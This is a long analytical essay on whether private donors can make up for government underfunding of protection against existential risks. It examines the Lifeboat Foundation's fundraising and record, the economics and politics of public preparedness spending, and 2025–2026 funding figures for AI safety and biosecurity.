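# Can private philanthropy be relied on to fund protection against existential technological risk when governments do not?

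## The claim and what relying on private money would require

Existential technological risk is the risk that a human technology destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. The most often discussed sources are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). For example, a laboratory-made virus could spread faster than anyone can produce a vaccine and leave too few survivors for humanity to recover. Mitigation is work that makes such a disaster less likely or less severe, including research, monitoring, treaties and regulation. For example, a DNA supplier can check its orders to avoid sending the genes of a deadly virus to an unknown customer.

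Governments pay for most protection against large dangers, such as armies and flood defences. Some people who worry about existential risks doubt that governments will pay for protection against them, or do so early enough, so they look to philanthropy. Philanthropy is private money that individuals, foundations or companies give for a public purpose without financial return, such as a retired software founder's gift to a university's vaccine research. Much of this money goes to voluntary organisations, which are private non-profit bodies that people fund and join by choice and that cannot tax or compel anyone. One example is a birdwatchers' society that buys marshland with its members' subscriptions.

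Protection against extinction is a public good, which means that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid, and that one person's use of it leaves no less for others. If a space agency pushes an asteroid off a collision course with Earth, people who paid nothing are as safe as people who paid. Asteroids are a natural danger, but paying for protection against them raises the same problem as paying for protection against technological risks. Public goods encourage free riding, which is enjoying the good while leaving others to pay for it. A billionaire is free riding if he would fund the asteroid mission if nobody else did, but keeps his money because he expects that somebody will.

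### The argument as the Lifeboat Foundation makes it

The Lifeboat Foundation, a small non-profit in Nevada, makes a plain case for private action. According to its brochure, governments "always react AFTER a disaster has happened", some disasters will leave no survivors, and so people must act beforehand. The second point matters most. Engineers learned to build safer ships and bridges from the ones that sank and collapsed, and a government that responds late to an ordinary disaster can at least do better the next time, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

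The Lifeboat Foundation's *FAQ* gives more reasons to doubt that the government will protect us. It argues that one government cannot protect the world. Preventing an arms race in nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules, one of the foundation's chief early worries) would take a strict, enforceable agreement among all governments, which the foundation thinks would be hard to get. A world government with absolute authority might reduce some risks, but it could also become an oppressor. The foundation adds that governments sometimes increase the danger, and its example is the US government's decision to post the "recipe" for the 1918 influenza virus on the internet. By the foundation's figures, that virus killed 20 to 50 million people.

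"Always" is too strong, though, because the foundation's own material has a counterexample. The Lifeboat Foundation's introduction to its asteroid programme recounts that in 1994 a committee of the US House of Representatives directed NASA to work with other countries' space agencies and catalogue, within ten years, 90% of the comets and asteroids wider than a kilometre that cross Earth's orbit. In 2005 Congress extended the search to objects wider than 140 metres. Both steps were taken before any asteroid had destroyed a city. By the time Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, published its review *Asteroid Detection*, NASA was reporting that it had found every near-Earth asteroid as large as the one that scientists believe killed the dinosaurs.

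This still leaves a weaker claim, that governments often act late or pay too little, which is enough for the argument to continue. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, one of the foundation's donors and advisers, offered some testimony for it from his time on a board that advised the US Army on science. He said people there were acutely aware of the danger of engineered pathogens, but the work lacked the necessary funding and national priority.

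### What the foundation planned and what it raised

Eric Klien founded the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002, after the September 11 attacks, according to its *Advisory Board* page. He had made money from shares, an online matchmaking service and a web-hosting company, and in 1993 he had started a project to build a floating city in the Caribbean, independent of existing governments. The foundation planned "shields" to prevent disasters and "preservers" to help people survive them. The early shields were to guard against asteroids, bioweapons and pandemics, attacks on the internet, and nanoweapons. The foundation also listed later shields against nuclear war, unfriendly AI and particle-accelerator accidents, and long-range ones against hostile aliens, black holes and the sun's growth into a red giant.

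In January 2026 the programmes on the Lifeboat Foundation's website were still mostly reports, proposals and invitations to send in ideas. The foundation had "begun design" on a space habitat, and its nanotechnology plan was at version 0.90.2.13. It has published books and recruited many advisers. An October 2006 copy of Wikipedia's *Lifeboat Foundation* article lists 221, and the foundation now claims more than 3,000, including five Nobel laureates (two of them on a memorial board). Reporters at Protos, a cryptocurrency news site, looked for evidence of work on the shields and found that the foundation had shared none publicly (*Lifeboat Foundation can’t explain where its crypto donations go*).

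The Lifeboat Foundation's *All Donors* page lists 6,205 donors by name, with the sums they gave. The fifteen entries of $10,000 or more add up to about $400,000, or some $20,000 a year over two decades. The largest, $134,438, is from the early Bitcoin adopter Brian Cartmell. Jaan Tallinn, who later co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a much richer organisation in the same field, gave $10,600. Many donors gave a few hundred dollars and some gave ten. The foundation also created a membership tier called the Lifeboat 500, and one member described 500 people contributing as a start. The list shows ten active members. Six of them have paid only part of a $25,000 commitment, and three of those six have paid less than $1,000.

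Cryptocurrency complicates the total. The Lifeboat Foundation announced in September 2013 that its Bitcoin endowment was nearing $100,000 (*World’s first bitcoin endowment fund nears one hundred thousand dollars*, 2013) and in November that it had passed $500,000 (*World’s first bitcoin endowment fund passes half a million dollars*, 2013). Both press releases credit the same pledge of 500 bitcoins by Cartmell, so the growth came largely from a rise in Bitcoin's price. The foundation's donor list credits him with about 236 bitcoins, less than half of what he pledged.

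Protos (2021), in *What happened to the Lifeboat Foundation’s Bitcoin Endowment Fund?*, traced the 13 Bitcoin addresses that the foundation had made public. They had received 1,172.74 bitcoins, worth about $1.9 million around the times of deposit, and all but 31 had since been transferred out. The $1.9 million may overstate the gifts if the foundation moved coins among its own addresses. The foundation claimed to have raised $16 million in cryptocurrency. The only uses Protos could identify were buying cryptocurrency-mining equipment and trading to diversify the fund.

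Tax returns would normally settle such a question, but the foundation filed none for three consecutive years, and in 2020 the US Internal Revenue Service automatically revoked its tax exemption. The last paperwork Protos could find dated from 2016. A directory entry, Gudsy's *Lifeboat Foundation*, lists the organisation as tax-exempt again with a ruling date of August 2024, so it has probably regained its status.

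Whichever figure is right, it is tiny compared with the foundation's own estimate of what protection costs. In the FAQ, the foundation backs a $100 billion programme to speed up defences against biological viruses. The highest available figure, $16 million, is about one six-thousandth of that.

### Where the argument can break

Written out as premises, the case for private action goes like this:

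1. Governments will not fund enough mitigation in time.
2. Existing charities and foundations will not either.
3. New private organisations can raise the money and do the work.
4. So people should found such organisations, and the rest of us can rely on them.

Nearly everything the Lifeboat Foundation writes on the subject supports premise 1. Even if it is right about premises 1 and 2, premise 3 could still be false. Suppose, for illustration, that adequate mitigation costs $10 billion a year, governments pay $3 billion and existing foundations pay $200 million. Premises 1 and 2 would both be true, and new organisations would have to raise the remaining $6.8 billion a year. The first two premises give no reason to think they could. If governments paid only $1 billion, the evidence for premise 1 would look stronger, but new organisations would have to raise $8.8 billion.

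Worse, donors may be slow for the same reasons governments are. According to the brochure, governments "and humanity in general" react too late, and humanity includes donors. Michael Anissimov, who raised funds for the foundation, wrote that existential risk creates a "loafer problem" in which "we always expect someone else to do it". He meant this free riding as a reason to give, but it is also a reason to expect that most people won't.

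Premise 3 can be true even if nearly everyone free rides, because a private programme needs only a few unusual people with money, while a government programme usually needs a legislature's support. Klien, for example, did not have to win a vote before he started. But protection then depends on how rich those few people are and how long they stay interested.

The second half of premise 3 is about doing the work, which money does not guarantee. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised this problem when he declined Klien's invitation to join the foundation's scientific advisory board. In his refusal, published on his blog as *Missing the boat* (Aaronson, 2005), he wrote that nobody can say with confidence which measures would protect against such unlikely events, and that some might even raise the risk. He also thought climate change, the loss of forests and fresh water, and nuclear proliferation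 were more pressing than runaway nanotechnology. A reader objected that a space ark would protect people against those dangers too. Aaronson answered that the chance of building one was also small, and pointed to the failure of Biosphere 2, the sealed habitat in Arizona. His objection applies most strongly to speculative projects like the ark, and much less to, say, a telescope that looks for asteroids, where people know what would count as success.

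Other parts of the work require powers a charity does not have, however much it knows. The foundation wants Congress to ban US government websites from publishing sensitive data on dangerous genomes, and it supports the government programme that removes weapons from the former Soviet Union. Only a legislature can pass the ban, and only states can give up the weapons. The foundation's plan therefore depends on governments to do much of what its brochure says they will not do in time.

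None of this refutes premise 3 in general. The Lifeboat Foundation is one small, poorly documented organisation, and later founders with far better connections have tried the same thing. For example, the former astronauts of the B612 Foundation sought private money for an asteroid-hunting telescope because, according to the Long Now Foundation's *Anthropocene Astronomy*, no government was searching in enough detail. OpenAI's founders also set it up as a non-profit in 2015.

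### Helping and being relied on

The conclusion at step 4 joins two claims: that people should found new organisations, and that private philanthropy can be relied on to fund protection. The first follows fairly easily, because a $5,000 grant that pays for a useful study nobody else would have funded helps even if the rest of the money never comes. The second needs much more support, because relying on private money means making plans, and giving up alternatives, on the assumption that the money will be there. A neighbour who sometimes drives people to hospital is worth having, but a town that closed its ambulance service because of him would be making a mistake.

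To rely on private money in this sense, one would need it to pass five tests. The cases below are invented.

| Test | What has to be true | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | Donors cover the gap between what the work costs and what governments pay. | A global network to detect new pathogens costs $1 billion a year, governments pay $700 million, and donors pay the other $300 million. | Donors pay $30 million, and most of the planned stations never open. |
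| Timing | The money arrives while the work can still prevent the disaster. | Donors pay for screening of DNA orders before cheap machines let amateurs print a virus at home. | Donations pour in after the first engineered outbreak. |
| Duration | The money lasts as long as the danger does. | An endowment pays a team of nuclear-weapons monitors for forty years. | The main donor takes up another cause in year five, and the team breaks up. |
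| Reach | Private bodies are able to do what the danger calls for. | A charity designs a safer laboratory procedure, and laboratories adopt it because it also saves them money. | A charity drafts an excellent treaty and cannot make any state sign it. |
| Independence | The funders do not profit from the risk, or have no hold over the work if they do. | A group that tests AI models lives on gifts from people with no stake in any AI company, and it publishes a result that delays a product. | The same group holds most of its endowment in shares of the company it tests, and it sits on the result. |

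All five tests have to hold for the same piece of work. Plentiful money for AI research does not help a pathogen network that runs out of funds. Private money might be reliable for one task and useless for another, so the answer need not be the same for the whole field. The amount test is the hardest to apply, because nobody knows what it would cost to make humanity safe. It is easier to apply to things with a price, such as a telescope or a stockpile of protective masks.

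The Lifeboat Foundation does better on some of these tests than its bank balance suggests. It was early. Klien was collecting money for protection against engineered pathogens and unfriendly AI in the 2000s, when few people gave to either cause. But the foundation also thought that molecular manufacturing might be possible by 2020, and it put some of its effort into a danger that has not arrived. Its record on duration is mixed. It is still running after 24 years, but most of its endowment is no longer at the addresses where donors could see it. It fails on amount by several orders of magnitude, and on reach wherever its plans depend on Congress or treaties. Independence was hardly an issue, since the three computer companies on its donor list, Hewlett-Packard, Sun Microsystems and Oracle, gave a total of $2,681.

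## Why governments underfund protection against existential risks

Premise 1 of the case for private action is that governments will not fund enough mitigation in time. Economists, lawyers and political scientists have argued that countries may leave one another to pay, that officials may have no experience to learn from, and that voters may not reward officials for preparing. These reasons apply more to some governments and dangers than to others.

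### Countries that leave the cost to each other

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the standard economic argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which applies the free-rider problem to countries. Even a large country that pays for protection against extinction bears the full cost and receives only a small part of the benefit. Much of the benefit goes to people who do not exist yet, so a world government would also capture only the part that goes to people alive today. Future people would gladly pay us vast sums to be a little more careful, but they have no way to do so.

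Suppose a worldwide network for detecting new pathogens costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to people alive today. A country that receives 4% of the benefit gains $4 billion. It would lose $6 billion by paying for the network alone, so it declines. If no country receives a larger share, they all decline, and the world misses a net gain of $90 billion.

A country will pay for the whole project if its share of the benefit is larger than the cost divided by the total benefit, which is 10% here. There are several ways to get over that line:

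| Payer | Share of the benefit | Gain | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 4% | $4 billion | $10 billion | Declines |
| Three such countries together | 12% | $12 billion | $10 billion | Pay |
| One large country | 25% | $25 billion | $10 billion | Pays |
| One country, if the network is worth $1 trillion | 4% | $40 billion | $10 billion | Pays |

Each member of the coalition of three has a reason to stay. If one left, the other two would gain only $8 billion from a $10 billion project, so they would give up and the leaver would get nothing. With a fourth member this reason disappears, because the remaining three would still go ahead and the leaver would get its $4 billion for free. We should therefore expect small coalitions that barely cover the cost, and a long wait before they form, since every country would prefer that three others paid for the project.

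No authority can tax states to fund protection, so each can wait for others to pay. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017), funded by Finland's foreign ministry, notes that treaties bind only the states that agree to join them. A few willing states can pay for some kinds of protection, but other kinds need every state to cooperate. Bostrom observes that any state with a space industry could build an asteroid defence for everyone. But if states agree to give up a dangerous line of research, a single state that carries on could cancel the benefit.

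Whether the United States is a large country in this sense depends on how we measure the benefit. It has about 4% of the world's population and about a quarter of its economic output. The United States pays for the network if the value of protection rises with income, but not if protection is worth the same to everyone.

For extinction risk, however, even 4% of the benefit can be enough to justify spending. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian politician, explains why in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). Economists value small reductions in risk by what people will pay for them. Someone who would pay $10,000 to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of death implicitly values a statistical life at $10 million. At that value, a programme that lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000 would be worth about $34 billion to the roughly 340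 million Americans alone, before counting foreigners or future generations. Leigh cites work by the economist Charles Jones on how much to spend on reducing existential risk from AI. On some of Jones's assumptions, spending 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing. In his baseline case, the figure is above 8%.

This makes free riding a weaker explanation for what large countries do. If the American government believed that the danger was real and that money would reduce it, self-interest would lead it to pay for a lot of protection. Free riding explains why Portugal or New Zealand might wait, but American underspending needs another explanation, such as disbelief or bad political incentives.

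Governments can, however, make future generations pay for part of their protection by borrowing. If a government issues a thirty-year bond to pay for a vaccine factory, taxpayers in the 2050s help pay for protection that they enjoy. But borrowing reaches one or two generations at most, and Bostrom is thinking about thousands.

### Dangers with no track record

Disbelief is understandable because nobody can show how large the danger is. Leigh compares existential risks with house fires. About one house in 300 catches fire each year, so a city can work out roughly how many firefighters it needs and an insurer can set a price. There is no such record for human extinction, so estimates rest on models, sparse evidence and expert judgement. Leigh worries that governments will use a figure that is too low, but a finance minister who wants to reject a programme can argue that the figure may be too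 high.

In *The tragedy of the uncommons*, the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener (2016) names this problem and contrasts it with the "tragedy of the commons", in which, for example, every fishing boat takes too much and the fish run out. He argues that societies can overcome tragedies of the commons because they learn from experience to act together. A village that has lost its fish once may agree on quotas the next time. Societies can't learn this way from rare catastrophes, and Wiener thinks this is a better argument for acting early than uncertainty is. We can safely wait and see about most things we are uncertain about, such as next year's wheat price.

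Wiener lists several ways people misjudge extinction risks. They judge a danger by how easily they can recall an example, and they can't recall an extinction. They also go numb as the number of victims rises. The Global Priorities Project describes a 1992 study in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save birds from drowning in uncovered oil ponds. The group told about 2,000 birds offered $80, the group told about 20,000 offered $78, and the group told about 200,000 offered $88. If people think about human deaths the same way, a danger to eight billion lives will get about as much money as a danger to eight million. Wiener adds that the law deters catastrophes too weakly, which makes sense, because nobody could sue a laboratory director over an accident that destroyed the courts.

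As a result, he argues, experts worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public tends to worry more than experts about vivid dangers that people have experienced. An elected government that follows public concern will therefore spend less on preventing rare catastrophes than experts want.

That doesn't prove the experts right. The Lifeboat Foundation had plenty of scientific advisers when it was worrying about molecular manufacturing by 2020. Wiener himself warns that a badly chosen precaution can create a new catastrophic risk. The Global Priorities Project gives the example of solar radiation management, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying and nobody resumed it within a few months, the planet would warm very fast. A government that refuses to fund a project like this may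 be neglecting the future, or it may have a reasonable concern about what happens when the spraying stops.

### What voters reward

Natural disasters happen often enough for researchers to test how voters respond to preparation. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied U.S. presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, using county results and data on disaster damage and federal spending. They divided the spending into relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and firefighter training. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, a ratio of almost 16 to 1.

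Healy and Malhotra then estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with the money a county had received over the three years before an election. Some counties always vote Republican, and in some years Democrats do well everywhere. To keep these patterns from distorting the result, they compared each county with itself in other years and removed the national swing in each election.

Disaster relief won votes for the president's party, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the party gained about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 of relief. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris.

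They also estimated what preparedness spending achieves:

1. When preparedness spending over two election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower.
2. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so this saved about $49.4 million.
3. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so an extra 1% cost $6.7 million.
4. Dividing the saving by the cost gives $7.37 of avoided damage per dollar within a single cycle.

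A levee keeps working after the next election, so Healy and Malhotra also counted the later savings. They discounted future savings at 4% a year and assumed that the protection wears out at 6% a year. They estimated total savings of about $15 for each dollar spent.

People often quote the $15 figure without its large uncertainty. The standard error on the 0.105% estimate implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 per dollar in a single cycle. Preparedness pays for itself even at the bottom of that range, but by a much smaller margin. The $15 figure is also an average. As Healy and Malhotra acknowledge, if governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will do less good than the dollars already spent.

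The best-supported explanation for why voters ignore useful preparedness spending is that they respond to money they personally receive, which nearly all such spending does not provide. Richard Posner, an American judge, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that officials with short terms have little reason to reduce risks that may not materialise until they have left. This is plausible, but it doesn't fit the election data very well. Healy and Malhotra looked separately at preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term, when the president responsible was still in office to take the credit, and those projects won no votes either. The largest projects also did no better than small ones.

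Other evidence suggests that voters do care about preparedness. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that voters are more interested in preparedness than legislators think. Both findings could be true, since a voter may tell a researcher that flood defences matter and then choose a president for other reasons. But if legislators are wrong about what voters want, better information could fix some of the underspending. One federal programme gives this idea modest support. In the late 1990s, Project Impact gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters, and the work was widely publicised locally and involved many residents. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the vote for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9% more favourable in those counties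 than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, since the chosen communities may have differed in other ways. The programme helped to limit the damage from an earthquake near Seattle in February 2001, but the Bush administration cancelled it that same day.

This argument applies only partly to extinction. Governments underprepare for floods partly because relief competes with preparation for politicians' attention. Nobody could hand out relief after an extinction, so politicians would have no reason to wait and send cheques, but they still gain almost nothing by preparing. Engineered pandemics that leave most people alive are more like floods, because a government can win gratitude for the cheques it sends during the outbreak.

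### What governments spend now

Governments do spend money on these risks, but the sums for AI are small. The UK's AI Security Institute studies what advanced AI systems can do and develops ways to reduce the risks. DSIT, the British technology ministry, plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. Inflation will reduce what that money can buy each year.

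That money is part of a much larger programme to promote AI. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports £2 billion for the British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The institute's £240 million over four years is 12% of that. The ministry is also funding a twentyfold expansion of the country's AI research computing and providing up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit. According to Leigh's lecture, this kind of imbalance arises because a more capable AI system brings profits or strategic advantage to whoever builds it, while a safer one also protects rivals and future generations, who pay nothing.

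The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave NIST at least $55 million for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. The administration's 2027 request would raise CAISI's budget from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. NIST (2026) says the purpose is to speed up innovation, widen adoption of American AI, and achieve dominance over foreign competitors. The same request would cut total funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

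In June 2026, a Democratic and a Republican representative released a draft bill that would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 (Tech Jacks Solutions, 2026). Even if the bill passed, CAISI would receive none of this money until Congress also passed an appropriation. The European Union also has an AI Office, which enforces its AI Act on makers of general-purpose models.

The British and American bodies together have about $90 million a year. Jones's lower figure, one per cent of American GDP, is about $300 billion. The comparison is a bit unfair to governments, because Jones asks what a given reduction in risk would be worth, and nobody has a list of useful AI safety projects that adds up to $300 billion. Other agencies also fund research that may make AI safer. But even a hundredth of $300 billion is more than thirty times what the two bodies get.

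Pandemics should be an easier case, because governments have just been through one. Leigh treats SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as earlier warnings that governments failed to act on. By early 2020, many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment, testing capacity and plans for a surge of patients. Governments found the money once people were dying. Leigh cites Jones's figure of around 4% of GDP for the cost of limiting deaths during COVID-19.

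Preparation for the next pandemic was much harder to fund. In September 2021 the Biden administration published *American Pandemic Preparedness*, a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years on faster vaccines, better tests and early warning. In March 2022 it asked Congress for $88.2 billion over five years. Congress funded neither proposal, although COVID-19 had by then killed close to a million Americans. It did continue regular spending, and for the 2024 fiscal year it gave about $1 billion to the agency that develops vaccines and drugs against biological threats and almost as much to the national stockpile. These sums are substantial, but the 2022 request would have added almost $18 billion a year.

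### Do governments pay once a danger is proven?

Legislatures do often spend heavily once a risk has been demonstrated. After the September 11 attacks, the United States invested heavily in protecting passenger jets. A year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of California voters approved borrowing $4.1 billion for flood control, mostly in the Central Valley. The measure won 67% of the vote in Los Angeles County, which had little to gain directly.

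Governments sometimes act on a threat after seeing it demonstrated without anyone being hurt. NASA was ordered to catalogue asteroids in 1994, just after astronomers had watched fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and it is now building a space telescope to find smaller ones. The best example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It came into force in 1989, only a few years after scientists discovered the damage. The treaty also shows that free riding doesn't always prevent cooperation. The Global Priorities Project notes that nearly every state has ratified it, although it has no central enforcement body and many of the benefits go to future generations.

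National security is another reason that states pay. The United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War because they could have been used against Americans. Governments can also fund AI testing for security reasons, and in 2025 the British and American AI institutes both removed the word "safety" from their names. But states spend on security mostly to protect themselves from each other. A government that worries about a rival's AI may pay to test the rival's models and also to build its own more quickly, and building faster may add to the danger.

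A demonstration of the danger helps only if it leaves enough time to prevent the disaster. Scientists could measure ozone loss while it was still reversible, and the ozone layer should recover fully by the middle of this century. An engineered virus might come without such a warning. Its first release could be a small laboratory accident that frightens legislators into action, or it could start the pandemic. Bostrom lists a major but survivable catastrophe among the things that might increase support for mitigation, and calls it the worst possible way to get people's attention.

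Even a disaster that clearly demonstrates a risk has only a short effect on priorities. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents ranked the repair of levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2% of the city's voters named hurricane protection as their main concern. After an earlier hurricane, Betsy, struck the city in 1965, the federal government began a project to strengthen the levees. The planned completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, and the work was still unfinished when Katrina struck in 2005.

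After a scare, governments can also spend money on the wrong things. Healy and Malhotra suggest that airline security may have received too much attention after 2001. After a pandemic, a government might stockpile drugs against the last virus and neglect the sensors that would detect a new one.

Premise 1 is therefore true in the sense that governments spend too little and often start late, though they do spend something. It is weakest for asteroids, which astronomers can count and which one rich country can deal with for everyone. For pandemics, governments pay for a modest level of protection and vote down the large plans. The premise is strongest for new technologies such as advanced AI, where there is no long record, rivals also benefit from safety, and the two leading public testing bodies share less than $100 million a year. If private donors are to make up for this, their money is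 most useful before a danger has been demonstrated to everyone.

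## How existing donors and charities respond to disasters that have not happened

Premise 2 of the case for private action is that existing charities and foundations will not fund enough mitigation in time either. There is some reason to hope they will, because a foundation does not have to win elections and can pay for a virus detector even if it gets no credit for doing so. AI risk is a good area in which to check how often donors fund such work, because a fairly small group of funders supplies most of the money and many of them publish figures.

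### What donors give for AI safety

AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes. It includes policy work, training new researchers, and research on keeping AI systems under human control. Manifund, a website where donors fund projects in public, keeps a list of the main funders. The table adds up the figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) as of November 1.

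| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss non-profit that also makes investments | $30M | $100M |
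| Astralis Foundation | Pool of more than a dozen donors | not given | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's grant programme, which Moskovitz joined in 2026 | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | Shared grant rounds for several donors | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's science foundation | $10M | $20M |
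| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that also makes grants | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | not given | $10M |
| Manifund | Open funding website | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | $1.2M | $4M |
| **Total** | | **$566M** | **$1,852M** |

By this count, giving will more than triple in a year. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly known as Open Philanthropy, gave 72% of the 2025 total, and everyone else on the list gave the remaining $157 million. Coefficient Giving's share of the expected 2026 total is lower, at 54%, because the others expect to increase their giving faster.

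Some of the rows share a donor, however. Moskovitz is also providing $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If nearly all of Coefficient's billion comes from him and Tuna, the couple will supply about 56% of the 2026 total.

Manifund warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money is counted twice. Coefficient, for example, gives money to BlueDot, which then gives some of it away. Even if every dollar in the BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons rows also appeared elsewhere in the table, counting it once would lower the 2026 total by only $64 million, or about 3%.

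The guesses are a bigger problem. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Macroscopic plans to give "up to" $100 million across all its interests, including animal welfare. But if Coefficient gives its billion and everyone else gives only half the amounts predicted in the table, the total would still be about $1.43 billion, two and a half times the 2025 figure.

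Funders also define the field differently. Manifund's $409 million for Coefficient includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a 2025 figure of $351 million for technical AI safety, security and building up the field. With that figure, the 2025 total is $508 million and Coefficient's share is 69%, so the picture hardly changes. By the same measure, Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $352 million in August 2026 alone, as much as in all of 2025.

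Grantmakers are now in short supply, as well as money. Luke Muehlhauser, who runs one of Coefficient's AI teams, argues in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that dozens of philanthropists hope to give or invest tens of billions of dollars over the next several years, but very few people can find and check projects for them. He expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says that when Coefficient hires one fewer, the money that person would have granted usually sits in an account for another year. At $30 million each, Coefficient would need about 33 more grantmakers to give away another billion dollars a year. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grant teams now.

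One reader doubted this because he could immediately name five organisations that could make good use of an extra $10 million. Muehlhauser replied that some groups want money from donors other than Coefficient, some have plans that are useful but not as good as Coefficient's other options, and some are waiting for somebody to look at their case. The last reason matters most for premise 2, because it means that money can arrive late even when a donor is rich and convinced of the danger.

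### How large these sums are

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). Much of this pays for data centres that train and run AI systems. The planned spending is about 390 times the donors' total in the table's 2026 column.

The comparison gives some idea of how fast AI is growing, but it doesn't mean that $1.85 billion is too little for donors to spend on making it safe. A building's fire alarms cost far less than the building, and the table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety work.

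Outside companies, private donors may well fund most of the work aimed specifically at catastrophic risks from AI. The British and American AI testing bodies together have about $90 million a year. Private donors gave six times that in 2025 and may give twenty times that in 2026. Public money also reaches AI safety by other routes, such as AI Forge, a programme of two American research agencies that offers universities about $1.5 million per award, so the true gap between private and public funding is smaller.

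Climate change is the usual comparison within philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts private giving to limit climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times its estimate of what AI safety received in 2024. That ratio implies about $600 million for AI safety in 2024. Manifund's total for 2025 is lower, even though Coefficient's own AI giving doubled between the two years, so the two totals must cover different things.

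Newer climate figures are higher. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave climate causes between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024. This is 21 to 33 times Manifund's AI total for 2025, but only 6 to 10 times its forecast for 2026. ClimateWorks also calculates that climate received about 2.1% of philanthropic giving worldwide, which implies a total of roughly $700 billion a year. AI safety received less than 0.1% of that amount in 2025.

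### Private money against engineered pandemics

Giving for biosecurity is harder to count, because a vaccine factory or a disease laboratory protects people from natural outbreaks as well as engineered ones. Counting vaccines, disease surveillance and research on how germs make people ill, foundations may give about $1 billion a year, most of it from a few large health funders such as the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and only a small part of the money goes towards protection against pandemics that could end civilisation.

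The donors who fund AI safety also supply much of the private funding for biosecurity. Coefficient Giving gave $30 million for biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives much less. In 2025, it gave 7% of its $34 million, or about $2.4 million, to biosecurity and 86% to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

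The non-profit SecureBio looks for new pathogens by reading all the genetic material in samples of waste water and nasal swabs. Most detection systems check samples against a list of known germs, so they could miss a virus engineered to match nothing on the list. SecureBio's method takes fourteen days from collecting a sample to getting a result, and by then a fast virus could have spread widely. In *Building a three day early warning*, SecureBio announced a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut this to three days within a year. It also said that a system to protect a whole country would take much more money, and that it hopes to show philanthropists and governments what one would cost.

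Governments provide most of the money for protection against pandemics. In September 2026 Ethiopia, Norway and the United Kingdom pledged $240 million to CEPI, a coalition that develops vaccines against epidemic diseases, for its work from 2027 to 2031 (CEPI 2026). Engadget's *The UK is investing $134 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab* reports that the British government has also committed £100 million to a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and speed up vaccine development.

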